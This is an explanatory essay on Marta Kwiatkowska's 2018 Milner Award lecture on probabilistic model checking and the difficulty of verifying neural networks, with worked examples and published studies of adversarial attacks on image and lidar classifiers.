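# Marta Kwiatkowska's 2018 Milner Award lecture: probabilistic verification and the problem of machine learning

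## What was the award for, and what did the lecture set out to show?

Marta Kwiatkowska is a Polish and British computer scientist at the University of Oxford. She works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated requirement. Much of her research deals with systems that behave partly at random, such as Bluetooth devices, which wait for random intervals before trying again to transmit. She helped develop probabilistic model checking, which uses algorithms to compute how likely such a system is to meet its requirement. That work won her the Royal Society Milner Award for 2018, which comes with an invitation to give a public lecture. In her lecture, "When to trust a self-driving car…", she asked how far such guarantees could extend to software that learns from examples.

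### The award

The Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of sciences, gives the Milner Award each year to a European researcher for outstanding achievement in computer science. Microsoft Research supports the award, which is named after Robin Milner (1934–2010), a British pioneer of the theory of programming. A researcher who has lived in Europe for twelve months is eligible, according to the Royal Society's *Milner Award and Lecture* page. The Society's Council chooses the winner on the advice of a committee from the British, French and German academies. The winner receives a bronze medal and £5,000.

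Kwiatkowska was the seventh winner and, according to the University of Oxford's notice *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska announced as Milner Award Medallist*, the first woman to win. The citation was for her "contribution to the theoretical and practical development of stochastic and quantitative model ...". "Stochastic" means involving chance, and "quantitative" covers numerical properties such as time or energy. The citation does not mention neural networks, so the award was for her older work, and the lecture went beyond it.

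The Royal Society (2017) announced the award on 18 July 2017, among seventeen medals and prizes, and scheduled the lecture for the following year. Kwiatkowska gave it at the Society's building in London on 20 November 2018. It was a talk for the general public. The Lecture List's *When to trust a self-driving car* advertised it as an hour-long event starting at 6:30 pm, with free entry and no registration.

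Six years earlier, she had also given a "Milner Lecture", which is unrelated to the award lecture except in name. Before Milner left Edinburgh for Cambridge, he gave the university money for an annual lecture by an outsider whose theoretical work mattered for practical computing, according to the University of Edinburgh's page *The Milner Lecture*. Kwiatkowska's lecture, in September 2012, was about ubiquitous computing, the spread of small connected computers into homes, clothing and the human body. The slides from a later version, Kwiatkowska's *Sensing everywhere* (2014), cover pacemakers and computers made of DNA, which she used again in the 2018 lecture, but not neural networks.

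Her career explains the change. She took her doctorate at Leicester in 1989 in the theory of concurrency, which studies systems whose parts run at the same time and interact. Milner had helped to found that theory, and he described a process as a set of states with actions leading from one to the next. Adding a probability to each step gives something close to the models analysed by PRISM, the probabilistic model checking software that Kwiatkowska developed with David Parker, Gethin Norman and others, at Birmingham from 1999 and later at Oxford. Her first paper on the safety of neural networks appeared in October 2016. The following July she gave a keynote on it at Computer Aided Verification, a leading conference in her field, according to the list of talks on the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska* page.

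### Model, specification, verification, synthesis

The lecture depends on four terms. Kwiatkowska defined three of them on one slide of a later version, *When to trust a self-driving car…*, which she gave in London in 2019.

A model is a "rigorous, mathematical abstraction" of a system. A model of a pacemaker, for example, might contain only the device's possible states and the delays between its pulses. In *Understanding Ubiquitous Computing*, Milner (2008) wrote that the evidence that one model correctly realises another can be a mathematical proof, but the evidence that a physical object realises a model has to come from observation. A proof about a model of a car therefore applies to the car only as far as observation supports the model.

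A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do, but not how, against which someone checks the system. Writing a good one is harder than it sounds, and Milner (1986) gave an example in *Is Computing an Experimental Science?* Suppose a program has to join a table of employees and their grades to a table of grades and salaries. A first specification might require only that the output be a table of names, grades and salaries. A program that ignored both inputs and always returned one row, a lecturer called Bloggs on £8,000, would satisfy it, and a proof that it did so would be valid but useless. Milner's tighter specification also requires the name and grade columns of the output to reproduce the first table, and the grade and salary columns to reproduce the second.

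Kwiatkowska gives numerical examples of specifications. A pacemaker must keep the heart between 60 and 100 beats per minute, and the probability of a car crashing in the next hour must be less than 0.001.

Verification is proof that a model *M* satisfies a specification *φ*. Unlike a test, which examines only some of a system's possible behaviours, a proof covers everything the model can do, including the worst case. Kwiatkowska is interested in automated verification, in which an algorithm does the proof and an engineer with no training in logic can run it.

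Synthesis instead starts from *φ* alone and looks for an *M* that satisfies it, so the design is correct by construction and needs no separate check. This is difficult in general, especially when the requirement includes numbers. In her 2014 slides, Kwiatkowska listed easier versions that researchers tackle first. One keeps the design fixed and searches only for good parameter values, such as the delays in a pacemaker.

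### A program that nobody wrote

A neural network fits badly into this scheme. The most important kind in the lecture is the classifier, which takes an input such as a camera image and returns one label from a fixed list, for instance "red light" or "green light". Kwiatkowska (2018) described the problem mathematically in *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, the slides for a tutorial in Marseille two months before the lecture. Let *f* be the function that gives each image the label a human would give it. The network computes another function, *f′*, which approximates *f* using a finite set of training examples, each an image with its correct label.

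The network is a stack of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer takes a list of numbers *x* from the layer below and passes on max(*xW* + *b*, 0), where *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of offsets, and the maximum replaces every negative number with zero. The bottom layer receives the pixels, and the top layer's output determines the label. Training adjusts *W* and *b* in every layer until the network's labels match those given in most of the examples.

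In an ordinary program, a programmer writes down the rule, and a colleague can check it against the specification. Nobody writes the rule that a neural network follows, which is spread across its weights, often millions of them. Most of the specification is also missing, because no document defines *f*. Engineers know the value of *f* for images that people have labelled, but they would have to ask a person about any other image.

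### What survives of the lecture

The Royal Society webcast the lecture live and recorded it. Oxford's computer science department lists the recording on its *Verification* video page under a slightly different title, "When to trust an autonomous car…". The recording is the only conclusive source for what Kwiatkowska said and showed that evening.

The abstract is a good guide to the topics Kwiatkowska planned to cover and their order, but it is weaker evidence of what she said than its past tense suggests. On the Royal Society's *When to trust a self-driving car* page, the lecture "gave an overview" of applications, "described" work on synthesis and "explored" the problem of learning. The Lecture List carried the same text in the future tense as an advance notice, so somebody changed the verbs afterwards. The abstract names no particular device or experiment.

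The most detailed written source is the set of slides from her talk on 21 November 2019 to a joint seminar of the London Mathematical Society and a specialist group of BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain. She marked them "Based on 2018 Milner Award Lecture", but she must have changed some of them since the lecture, because they cite papers from 2019 conferences. The Marseille slides show that some of the neural network material existed by September 2018, including an example of a traffic light that a network misclassified after a change to one pixel. She could therefore have used that material in the Royal Society lecture, but the slides don't prove that she did.

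Kwiatkowska gave the talk often. The University of Reading's *Annual Morley Distinguished Seminar* (2018) notice lists it for 26 November, six days after the Royal Society lecture, with the same abstract. She also gave it for the Turku Centre for Computer Science in Finland in August 2019 and, online, for the National Academy of Sciences, India, in July 2020. Videos of these two talks show how she explained the material, but each is evidence only of what she said on that date. The title changed over the years, from "When to trust a robot…" at the Hay Festival in 2017 to *When to trust AI…* (2023) for a conference in Warsaw.

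### The argument

In the 2019 version, Kwiatkowska started with the excitement about robots and self-driving cars, some of which were on trial in Oxford. She presented the car as a complex engineering problem centred on software. The software has to interpret camera images, combine readings from several sensors, predict what other road users will do, plan a route and control the vehicle. Deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) was taking over more of this work. She then asked the audience whether they would trust such a car, shared some unwelcome recent news and asked, "How can this happen if we have 99.9% accuracy?"

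An error rate of one in a thousand is less reassuring than it seems. At that rate, a system that classified ten images a second would get 36 of the 36,000 images it processed in an hour wrong. Most of those errors might be harmless, but accuracy is an average over a collection of test images, so a passenger can't tell from it whether the network will read the next traffic light correctly.

She then said that a self-driving car is safety-critical, so its makers owe the public guarantees, and if it fails, someone must be able to establish who is accountable. This demand motivates the rest of the talk. She used "guarantee" to mean a proof in the sense of verification, usually one about probabilities, because any real system involves randomness, uncertainty and risk.

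Kwiatkowska used case studies from outside motoring to show that this was possible. She and her colleagues checked a pacemaker against a safety requirement and then searched for better timings. In a security study, colleagues attacked a wristband that identifies its wearer by heart signal, using a statistical model of heartbeats to fool it. In DNA computing, models predicted how strands would fold and how reliably a molecular machine would calculate.

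In all of these cases, researchers could write down a usable model of the thing they cared about, which they could not do for the car's perception. The abstract also lists self-driving cars among the applications of probabilistic modelling, but none of the slides headed "Case study" in the 2019 version concerns a car. In 2014 Kwiatkowska showed driving strategies for English villages that an algorithm had synthesised from map data. That is a planning problem, and solving it does not establish whether the car has recognised what is in front of it.

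The second half of the talk took up that difficulty. Sensors and object-detection software can fail, and machine learning "does not offer guarantees". Kwiatkowska showed how small changes to an image can make a network give a wrong answer, explained why learned software is hard to verify, and presented the first methods for proving that a network's decision holds for every input close to a given one. According to the abstract, the aim was correct behaviour both in situations the system had met in training and in new ones.

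Near the end of the lecture, Kwiatkowska showed a slide that reads "So have we solved the problem?" and then listed issues her methods did not yet address. Merging into traffic depends on social signals between drivers, a car may face moral decisions, and people may trust a robot too much or too little. She concluded that researchers need to know the limits of these systems, including deep learning.

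The last substantial slide was a tribute to Milner. Its first line, "From computers to ubiquitous computing, by 2020", was the title of a Royal Society meeting that Kwiatkowska had organised in 2008. Its main point was that computer science must keep "a live connection between theory and application", a phrase Milner had used when he set the terms of the Edinburgh lecture. Kwiatkowska offered her own lecture as a contribution to that aim. Milner had held this view since at least 1986, when he argued that the design of computing systems succeeds only with a grounding in theory, and that a theory's important concepts emerge only through long exposure to application.

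Milner also told a story in a 1986 lecture that is very close to Kwiatkowska's subject. John Cullyer, at a government research establishment in Malvern, had used a proof tool descended from one of Milner's to prove real microcomputers correct "or, more often, faulty!" Cullyer thought nobody should install a microcomputer where human lives are at risk without such a proof, and Kwiatkowska asked for much the same of self-driving cars. Milner said in the same lecture that "if a methodology doesn't scale up, then it isn't a methodology at all." In *Are we safe in self-driving cars?*, written for her department's magazine in the winter of 2017, Kwiatkowska put scaling the proofs up to large images first among the obstacles.

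## How does probabilistic model checking give a guarantee, and where had it worked?

Researchers developed the first algorithms for probabilistic model checking in the 1980s, mainly to check programs that make random choices, according to Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's 2025 survey of the method's uses, *Probabilistic Model Checking*.

### A worked example

In the 2019 version of her Royal Society lecture, Kwiatkowska gave a sample requirement, that the probability of a crash in the next hour be below 0.001, but no model to go with it. The model below and its numbers are invented for illustration.

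The model is a Markov chain, a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. These probabilities depend only on the present state. The car has three states, and each step lasts one minute.

| State now | Normal driving next | Sensor fault next | Crash next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Sensor fault | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Crash | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Because only the present state matters in this model, a fault that has lasted ten minutes is no more dangerous than a new one. An engineer who thinks the older fault is more dangerous has to add states, such as "fault for ten minutes", which is one reason models grow.

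The requirement also has to be precise enough for an algorithm to check. Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about what happens over time. In one version, the requirement is written P<0.001 (F≤60 crash), where F means "at some point in the future". The whole formula means that the probability of a crash within 60 steps must be less than 0.001. *Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2016) gives the example of an airbag that must deploy within 20 milliseconds of being triggered, with a probability of at least 0.999.

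To calculate the crash probability, let *n*(*k*) be the probability of a crash within *k* minutes for a car that is driving normally, and *f*(*k*) the same for a car with a sensor fault. Both are zero when *k* is zero. Each further minute follows from the table:

*n*(*k* + 1) = 0.99 *n*(*k*) + 0.01 *f*(*k*)

*f*(*k* + 1) = 0.899 *n*(*k*) + 0.1 *f*(*k*) + 0.001

After one minute, *f* is 0.001 and *n* is still zero, because a car can't crash without first having a fault. After two minutes, *n* is 0.00001. After sixty, *n* is about 0.00065, which is below 0.001, so the model meets the requirement.

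This calculation covers every possible sequence of sixty steps, each weighted by its probability, rather than a sample of them, so the result is a proof about the model. Some requirements have no time limit, for example that the car never crashes. For these, the software usually solves a set of equations, one for each state, by repeated approximation, so the answer is correct only to within a small numerical error.

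If the probability of a sensor fault is 0.02 instead of 0.01, the crash probability rises to about 0.0013 and the requirement fails. It starts to fail at a fault probability between 0.015 and 0.016. The calculation is correct in either case, so a guarantee for a real car depends on measuring the fault rate well enough to tell 0.01 from 0.02.

### Adding choices

A Markov decision process is a Markov chain with added choices, made by a controller, a scheduler or an adversary. Suppose the car in the example can slow down whenever it has a sensor fault. Slowing down halves the probability of a crash in the next minute, to 0.0005, but raises the probability that the fault persists to 0.2. The car returns to normal with probability 0.7995.

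The algorithm now computes the highest and lowest crash probabilities over all possible ways of choosing. With a fault probability of 0.02, the highest is still about 0.0013 and the lowest is about 0.0007. If the designer has no control over the choice, the highest probability must meet the requirement, and it does not. If the car's own software makes the choice, it can meet the requirement by slowing down at every fault, and the algorithm also returns this strategy. The same calculation can therefore be used for synthesis as well as verification.

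Other road users also make choices, with their own aims. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) extends the approach to stochastic games, in which the outcome depends on both chance and the choices of several players.

PRISM automates all of this. The user describes each component of a system separately, in a small programming language, and PRISM combines them into one model. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion joint states, so PRISM stores models in a compressed form that exploits repeated patterns. Its developers first released it publicly in 2001, and by November 2016 they had counted more than 50,000 downloads and 300 papers by people outside the team.

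### Bluetooth

One of the most thorough studies with PRISM, which is not among the case studies in the 2019 slides, examines how two Bluetooth devices find each other. One device broadcasts on a changing sequence of 32 frequencies. The other listens on a single frequency for about 11 milliseconds and, if it hears nothing, sleeps for more than half a second before trying again. After each reply, the listening device waits for a random time in case its reply collided with another device's.

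Duflot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery*, modelled this process from the official Bluetooth specification. Nobody can know the two devices' clock values in advance, so the team checked all 17,179,869,184 possible starting states, split among 32 Markov chains. Calculating how long the first device would wait for two replies required about 56 billion states in each chain, and each chain took about four hours to build and check on an ordinary desktop computer of the time.

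The expected time for two replies, averaged over the random waits, was at most 5.177 seconds from any starting state. Only 518 starting states, about one in 33 million, reached that maximum, so a simulation of a million random starts would probably have missed them all. The team also traced the delay to the listening device, which may sleep up to eight times because it keeps tuning to frequencies that the other device isn't using at that moment.

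The exact figures also showed that the waits for the first and second replies are not independent. A device that has slept before its first reply is less likely to sleep before its second. Calculating the time for two replies from the time for one, on the seemingly harmless assumption that the waits are independent, therefore introduces a small error. This shortcut gave a 45.5% chance of two replies with no sleep at all, while the true figure was 46.1%.

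This is a full guarantee, though a narrow one. The model has only one listening device, so replies never collide. For three or more replies, the team had not managed to check every case. They also relied on their own understanding of the protocol to shrink the model. They cut one version from 941 billion states to 3.4 billion, and the time to check it from more than 15 hours to 2 seconds, largely by treating each period of sleep as one step instead of thousands.

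Bluetooth also suits the method unusually well because its probabilities are known from its design. The listening device picks one of 128 waiting times, each with a probability of 1/128.

### The pacemaker

A heart has no specification, so its model has to come from physiology. A pacemaker senses the heart's electrical activity and supplies a pulse when a beat is missing. *Quantitative verification of implantable cardiac pacemakers over hybrid heart models* (Chen, Diciolla and colleagues, 2014) connects a model of the pacemaker's software to a heart model of 33 cells, which pass electrical signals to one another with realistic delays. The modelled heart can switch at random between normal, slow and fast rhythms. The basic safety requirement is 60 to 100 heartbeats in every one-minute stretch.

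Another group had already checked the same pacemaker design exactly, but with a much cruder heart model, which could beat at any moment within a given interval. If a pacemaker is safe with that model, it is safe with any heart whose beats fall within those intervals. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the failure may depend on a rhythm that no real heart produces. Chen and colleagues wanted a more realistic heart model. Theirs was too complicated to check exactly, so they used statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from random simulations, with a stated error and confidence.

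In one simulation, the heart's natural rhythm was about 30 beats a minute and the pacemaker supplied extra beats. A harder test concerned racing in the upper chambers, which a pacemaker spreads to the whole heart if it matches every upper beat with a lower one. A more advanced design detects the racing and stops following the upper chambers until they slow down. It corrected the problem in 9,017 of 11,505 simulated runs, or 78%. Chen and colleagues stated that this figure was within one percentage point of the true probability, with 99% confidence.

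They seem to have miscalculated how many runs they needed. Their formula is *N* = log(2/*δ*)/2*ε*², where *ε* is the permitted error and 1 − *δ* is the confidence, and they set both *ε* and *δ* to 0.01. The formula requires the natural logarithm, which gives 26,492 runs. Their figure of 11,505 comes from a logarithm to base 10, and with that many runs the formula supports a confidence of only 80%. The usual normal approximation still gives about 99%, so the estimate is probably sound.

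The result falls far short of a safety guarantee, however. The pacemaker did not correct the dangerous rhythm in more than a fifth of the runs, and the heart model used no data from individual patients. Sampling also requires a very large number of runs when the probabilities are small. Under the formula, estimating a crash probability of about 0.001 to within 0.0001, with 99% confidence, takes about 265 million runs. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their method was not practical for small margins of error.

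The next step was synthesis, which means searching automatically for good settings. A pacemaker has adjustable delays, such as how long it waits for a natural beat before it supplies one. A short wait uses more of the battery, because the pacemaker supplies beats when natural ones would have come anyway, and replacing the battery means surgery. In *Synthesising robust and optimal parameters for cardiac pacemakers*, Kwiatkowska, Mereacre and colleagues searched for delays that were safe, stayed safe under small disturbances, and gave the lowest energy use or the best output of blood. In 2019 Kwiatkowska reported a "significant improvement over default values". As with the checking, this result applies to a model heart over a limited period.

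### The wristband and the DNA tile

Kwiatkowska's other case studies used probabilistic models for purposes besides proof. The security study attacked the Nymi band, a wristband whose proposed uses included opening doors and making payments. The researchers built their model from 41 volunteers' data, and the attack had a success rate of 80%, according to Kwiatkowska's 2019 slides. A study like this can show that a device is insecure but not that it is secure, and it needs only a model good enough to fool the device.

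The DNA study tested whether a model could predict an experiment. In DNA origami, hundreds of short "staple" strands fold one long strand into a shape. In *Guiding the folding pathway of DNA origami*, Dunn, Dannenberg and colleagues used a long strand that contained the same sequence twice, so that each of 76 pairs of staples could bind in two ways. This gives 2⁷⁶, or about 10²³, possible arrangements, but only a handful of well-formed shapes. Researchers can therefore learn something about how the strand folded from the shapes that appear.

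In the team's Markov chain, each step is the binding or unbinding of one part of one staple. The chain has far too many states for an exact calculation, so the team typically simulated 1,600 foldings for each design and compared the results with microscope images of real tiles. When they weakened the staples that join distant parts of the strand, the model predicted a strong shift towards one shape, and the images showed this shift. Another set of staples nearly eliminated a different shape, again as predicted.

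The prediction failed for one of the five designs because the model did not account for the energy needed to bend a staple. The team had added a long staple to this design that would have to bend sharply in every shape but one, so the real tiles favoured that shape.

Kwiatkowska's group has also applied verification, in the stricter sense, to DNA. Her *Research Overview* describes how probabilistic model checking automatically found a flaw in the design of a DNA transducer, a molecular component that converts one signal strand into another.

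### Probabilities that come from data

Hardly any of the probabilities for a self-driving car are set by design, so engineers have to estimate them, and the estimates may be wrong. In the invented example, suppose engineers recorded ten sensor faults in 1,000 minutes of normal driving. Their best estimate of the fault probability would be 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.005 to 0.018. Across that range, the probability of a crash within the hour runs from about 0.0003 to 0.0012. The car might therefore meet the requirement or fail it, and a calculation that used only 0.01 would not show this uncertainty.

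One answer is to use an uncertain Markov model, which gives some of its probabilities as ranges. The algorithm then computes the worst result that any values within those ranges allow. Here the worst case is 0.0012, so the engineers could not claim to meet the requirement. If they recorded ten times as much driving and found 100 faults, the interval would shrink to about 0.008 to 0.012. The worst case would then be just under 0.0008, and they could claim to meet the requirement, subject to the 95% confidence in the interval.

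This only partly answers the objection, because ranges allow for errors in the model's numbers but not for anything the modeller left out. Dunn and colleagues would not have learned that bending mattered by using wider ranges for the binding rates. Similarly, a confidence interval based on data from dry roads gives little information about driving in snow.

Data was the theme of a later prize lecture by Kwiatkowska, "Probabilistic model checking for the data-rich world". She gave it online on 5 May 2021 to accompany her 2019 Lovelace Medal from the computing body BCS, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *BCS Lovelace lecture* (2021). The synopsis on BCS's page for the recording distinguishes two roles for probability. Some systems use it deliberately, as Bluetooth does with its random waits. In artificial intelligence and robotics, it expresses uncertainty about the surroundings, and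 the probabilities usually have to come from data. In their 2025 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues include uncertain Markov models, which address this kind of uncertainty, in the field's recent expansion.

### Where the method is used now

The survey draws on about 400 papers that applied probabilistic model checking. Early work was mostly about randomised algorithms and communication protocols. More recently, researchers have moved towards synthesis, especially for robots. In one project, mobile robots worked for long periods in offices and care homes, and their control software ran the algorithms repeatedly as the map of the building changed. In a real-world trial, autonomous underwater vehicles followed synthesised strategies to collect data from sensors, and these strategies did better than ones designed by hand.

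The survey also includes industrial examples. Researchers at the engineering company ABB assessed the reliability of a control system with more than 100 components, and another team compared two airbag designs against the relevant safety standards. But the survey was written by PRISM's developers to describe successes. Most of its examples are also published analyses, and a published analysis of an airbag is weaker evidence than a manufacturer's decision to rely on that analysis.

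Size alone doesn't decide whether a check is feasible, so the survey gives no maximum size for a model. PRISM could handle the Bluetooth models, which had tens of billions of states, because their structure was regular enough to compress. Checks can require a lot of computation when a model has many components or the probabilities are very low, and a safety case for a car would involve both. Statistical model checking avoids building the whole model, but it works best for systems without choices and over limited periods.

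Some researchers have begun to include learned components in these models. The survey describes 2024 work by Radu Calinescu and colleagues, who treat a neural network's errors as another source of chance in a larger model. They applied this to mobile robots and to a system that monitors whether the driver of a partly automated car is paying attention. The approach needs a reliable estimate of how often the network is wrong in the conditions where it will be used.

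## Why did she say that machine learning is hard to verify?

Kwiatkowska asked in Marseille, and again in the 2019 version of her Royal Society lecture, how self-driving cars could fail despite 99.9% accuracy. Accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy is an estimate of risk, which *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) defines as the probability that the network mislabels an image, with each image weighted by how often it occurs. In the notation of the Marseille slides, risk is the probability that *f′*(*x*) differs from *f*(*x*) for a random image *x*.

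An average like this doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose one image in a thousand shows a red light against a low sun. A network that misreads all of those images and no others is 99.9% accurate. Errors can also cluster in time, because successive frames of a video are nearly the same. At ten images a second, 36 errors in an hour could be 36 isolated frames or one red light misread for 3.6 seconds.

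The weights depend on where the test images came from. A collection from dry streets gives almost no weight to snow, and a deliberately altered image has practically no weight in any collection. The Royal Society abstract distinguishes between situations that a system has met in training and those it hasn't, which matters here because engineers have the right answers only for the first kind. They can at least count the mistakes in those situations, but they have to assume that new situations will resemble the ones they tested.

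Huang and colleagues instead studied the safety of an individual decision. They asked whether the label for one image would stay the same under every small change that a person would ignore.

### Her reasons

The 2019 slides give Kwiatkowska's reasons in a few words each. Her papers, and other people's experience with similar networks, help to explain them.

She calls a network a black box. Its owner can read every weight, but a single weight rarely stands for anything a specification would mention, such as a lamp or a pedestrian. People who verify ordinary systems rely on knowing what the parts do. The Bluetooth team, for example, could treat a period of sleep as one step because they knew what the device did while it slept. Huang and colleagues' network for reading handwritten digits has 600,810 weights, and an engineer has no similar guide to which ones are safe to merge or ignore.

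Programming a network means matching patterns, not applying logic. Training picks up whatever image features go with the right label, relevant or not. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed American stop signs from a car and ran YOLO, a widely used object detector, on the pictures. YOLO found the sign in 30% of them, but in only 11% after the team cropped away the surroundings. The team concluded that the detector relied partly on the background. A sensible definition of a stop sign would not include its background.

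In ordinary software, a corner case is usually a condition that the programmer forgot, such as an empty list, and a tester can look for it by going through the branches of the code. A neural network has no branch for a case such as a red light partly hidden by a lorry. Its corner cases are images unlike any in its training set, and there are too many of those to check one by one. Kwiatkowska's group tested a traffic-light network that takes images of 112 by 112 pixels, each with three colour values. The contest that produced the network supplied 18,659 labelled images, but with 256 levels for each colour value, the number of possible images has more than 90,000 digits.

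In machine learning, examples determine how the program behaves, so errors and gaps in them become faults in the program. David Brailovsky won the contest, which was run by the dashcam company Nexar. In an account that Nexar published, he reported that correcting wrong labels raised accuracy, even though only a small part of the training set was mislabelled. Lu and colleagues found a gap when their classifier, trained on German traffic signs, couldn't recognise American stop signs. They had to add 150 of their own photographs.

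Kwiatkowska also calls training obscure. Engineers have to choose a training method and a loss function, the formula that measures how wrong an output is, with little theory to guide them. The Nexar entrants worked largely by trial and error. Guy Hadash, who came second, tried several standard improvements that made no difference. Alon Burg, who came third, suspected that cropping the lower half of each picture would help, but it seemed to make the learning worse. Without a theorem that a given training method produces safe networks, each network needs its own proof, and a new one each time it is retrained.

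Even for a single network, the proof may be too large to carry out. In her slides, Kwiatkowska mentions the awkward mixture of logic and real-valued functions. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero is in effect either on or off. For each pattern of on and off units, a network of such units is a linear formula, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible patterns. In her Marseille slides, she gave 300 units as the size that Reluplex, a leading exact method, had handled. VGG16, an image classifier on which Huang and colleagues tried their own method, has 138 million weights.

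### One pixel

Kwiatkowska's main evidence that this matters for safety is adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska wrote a program that finds them without looking inside the network (*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, 2017).

The program first uses an older vision algorithm to find the distinctive spots in an image. It then treats the search as a game. One player picks a spot, and the other picks a pixel near it and sets that pixel's colour values to the maximum or minimum. The program checks the network's label as it goes. A smaller total change earns a higher reward, so the search concentrates on the moves that have worked best.

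Wicker and colleagues ran the program on 1,000 of Nexar's dashcam images. In three of their examples, changing one pixel made the network label a red light as green, with 68%, 95% and 78% confidence. Confidence here is the network's own score for its label, not the chance that the label is right. The network first gave 500 of the images a label other than green, and the program got it to label all 500 green. On average, the program changed 3.23 colour values per image, or about one pixel, and took a fifth of a second.

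The network the paper cites is Burg's, which came third by Nexar's account, although both the paper and Kwiatkowska call it the winner of the challenge. Nexar gave credit for small models as well as accurate ones, and Burg's took up only 1.2 megabytes. Hadash wrote that nobody had reached the 95% accuracy that the Marseille slides give for the winning network, and the version that Wicker and colleagues retrained got about 87% of test images right. So the study shows that a small network, good enough for a prize, was fragile around every image in the test. It is weak evidence about the networks in production cars. The paper calls such cases "somewhat artificial", because a car's controller would also have other sensors to rely on.

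Finding adversarial examples was much easier than ruling them out. By the paper's estimate, the game for a large image has about 50,000¹⁰⁰ states, or 10⁴⁷⁰, compared with tens of billions for the Bluetooth models. That is far too many for the exact methods of probabilistic model checking to handle.

Huang and colleagues had earlier tested a network on images of German traffic signs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Their program took seconds to alter an image of an 80 speed limit sign so that the network read it as 30, with 99% confidence. A stop sign took about 20 minutes, and the network then labelled it a speed limit of 30 with 79% confidence. Some decisions are evidently much more fragile than others, and an accuracy figure doesn't show which. But these were single, tiny images, whereas a car approaching a sign gets a long series of larger ones.

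A car may also have lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. The 2019 slides include an attack on networks that classify such clouds. It comes from *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* (Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2019), which appeared after the Royal Society lecture. The attack deletes points, as if something had blocked the sensor's view. PointNet, one of the networks attacked, condenses a cloud into 1,024 numbers, each the largest value that any point produces for that number. Only the points that supply these values, typically 450 to 500 out of 2,048, affect the result. The attack removes points from this critical set until the label changes, then puts back any that it didn't need to remove.

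The table gives the share of objects that each network classified correctly. ModelNet40 is a standard collection of 3D shapes, and KITTI contains real lidar data from a car.

| Network and data | Nothing removed | 25% removed at random | 25% removed by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | 76.1% | 60.9% | 0% |
| VoxNet, KITTI | 71.5% | 55.5% | 0% |
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 82.5% | 79.4% | 17.9% |
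| PointNet, KITTI | 73.0% | 72.5% | 49.5% |

An engineer who tested PointNet only with random gaps would have thought it almost immune. Kwiatkowska's slides quote the most extreme result, VoxNet's fall to 0% on ModelNet40 after the loss of 6.5% of the input. PointNet held up much better on the real data. The team also used hand-drawn boxes to cut the objects out of the KITTI scenes, so they did not test whether a car would find the objects. None of these studies tested a camera and lidar together, which a car could use to check each other.

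### Are the examples artificial?

Kwiatkowska put this question on a slide, and in 2019 she answered it with a picture of real traffic signs in Alaska and a note that researchers need to consider physical attacks as well as digital ones. The Marseille slides had listed snow, damaged signs and changes of camera angle among the things a network should tolerate.

Lu and colleagues supported their objection with an experiment. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With one type of alteration, YOLO detected the altered signs 45% as often as the unaltered ones at the shorter distance, but 96% as often at the longer one. A car driving towards such a sign would therefore misread it only briefly. However, the test was not very demanding, because YOLO detected even the unaltered signs in only 28% of the photographs taken at the longer distance.

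Wicker and colleagues replied with a photograph of a traffic light in Oxford. Kwiatkowska reported in 2017 that adding 11 white pixels made YOLO label the light as an oven. Wicker and colleagues printed the altered picture and photographed it from several angles and distances, and YOLO still got it wrong. One printed picture is weak evidence about what happens on roads, but it shows that the effect can survive a change of viewpoint. By the end of 2017 some of the objectors had accepted this. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, made physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, although the changes had to be large.

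The best evidence about real cars supports the objectors. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models against published methods for hiding stop signs and 25 mph signs. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 tests, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, some attacks worked every time on a particular car's sign recognition.

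Part of the reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so an attack has to hide the sign whenever the car might detect it. If a sticker works 90% of the time and the car gets 20 independent chances, the sticker hides the sign all 20 times in only 12% of cases. The same memory makes it easier to plant a false sign, because one false detection is enough.

Wang and colleagues designed their attacks using publicly available networks, without knowing the cars' own software, and they tested driver-assistance systems, not driverless taxis. Yan and Yin (2025) still call adversarial examples a "huge risk" to automated driving in their review, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, but that now looks overstated for stickers on signs.

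But Kwiatkowska's argument holds even without an attacker. An adversarial example shows that a network can mislabel an image almost identical to one it labels correctly. Dirt or glare might produce a similar change by accident, and Huang and colleagues cite cases in which resizing, cropping or different lighting was enough to change the label. None of these experiments measures how often such accidental errors happen on the road.

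### Trusting the road record

Another answer to the question in the lecture's title is to trust a self-driving car once it has driven far enough with few enough accidents. This approach doesn't require a definition of a red light, and it tests the whole car.

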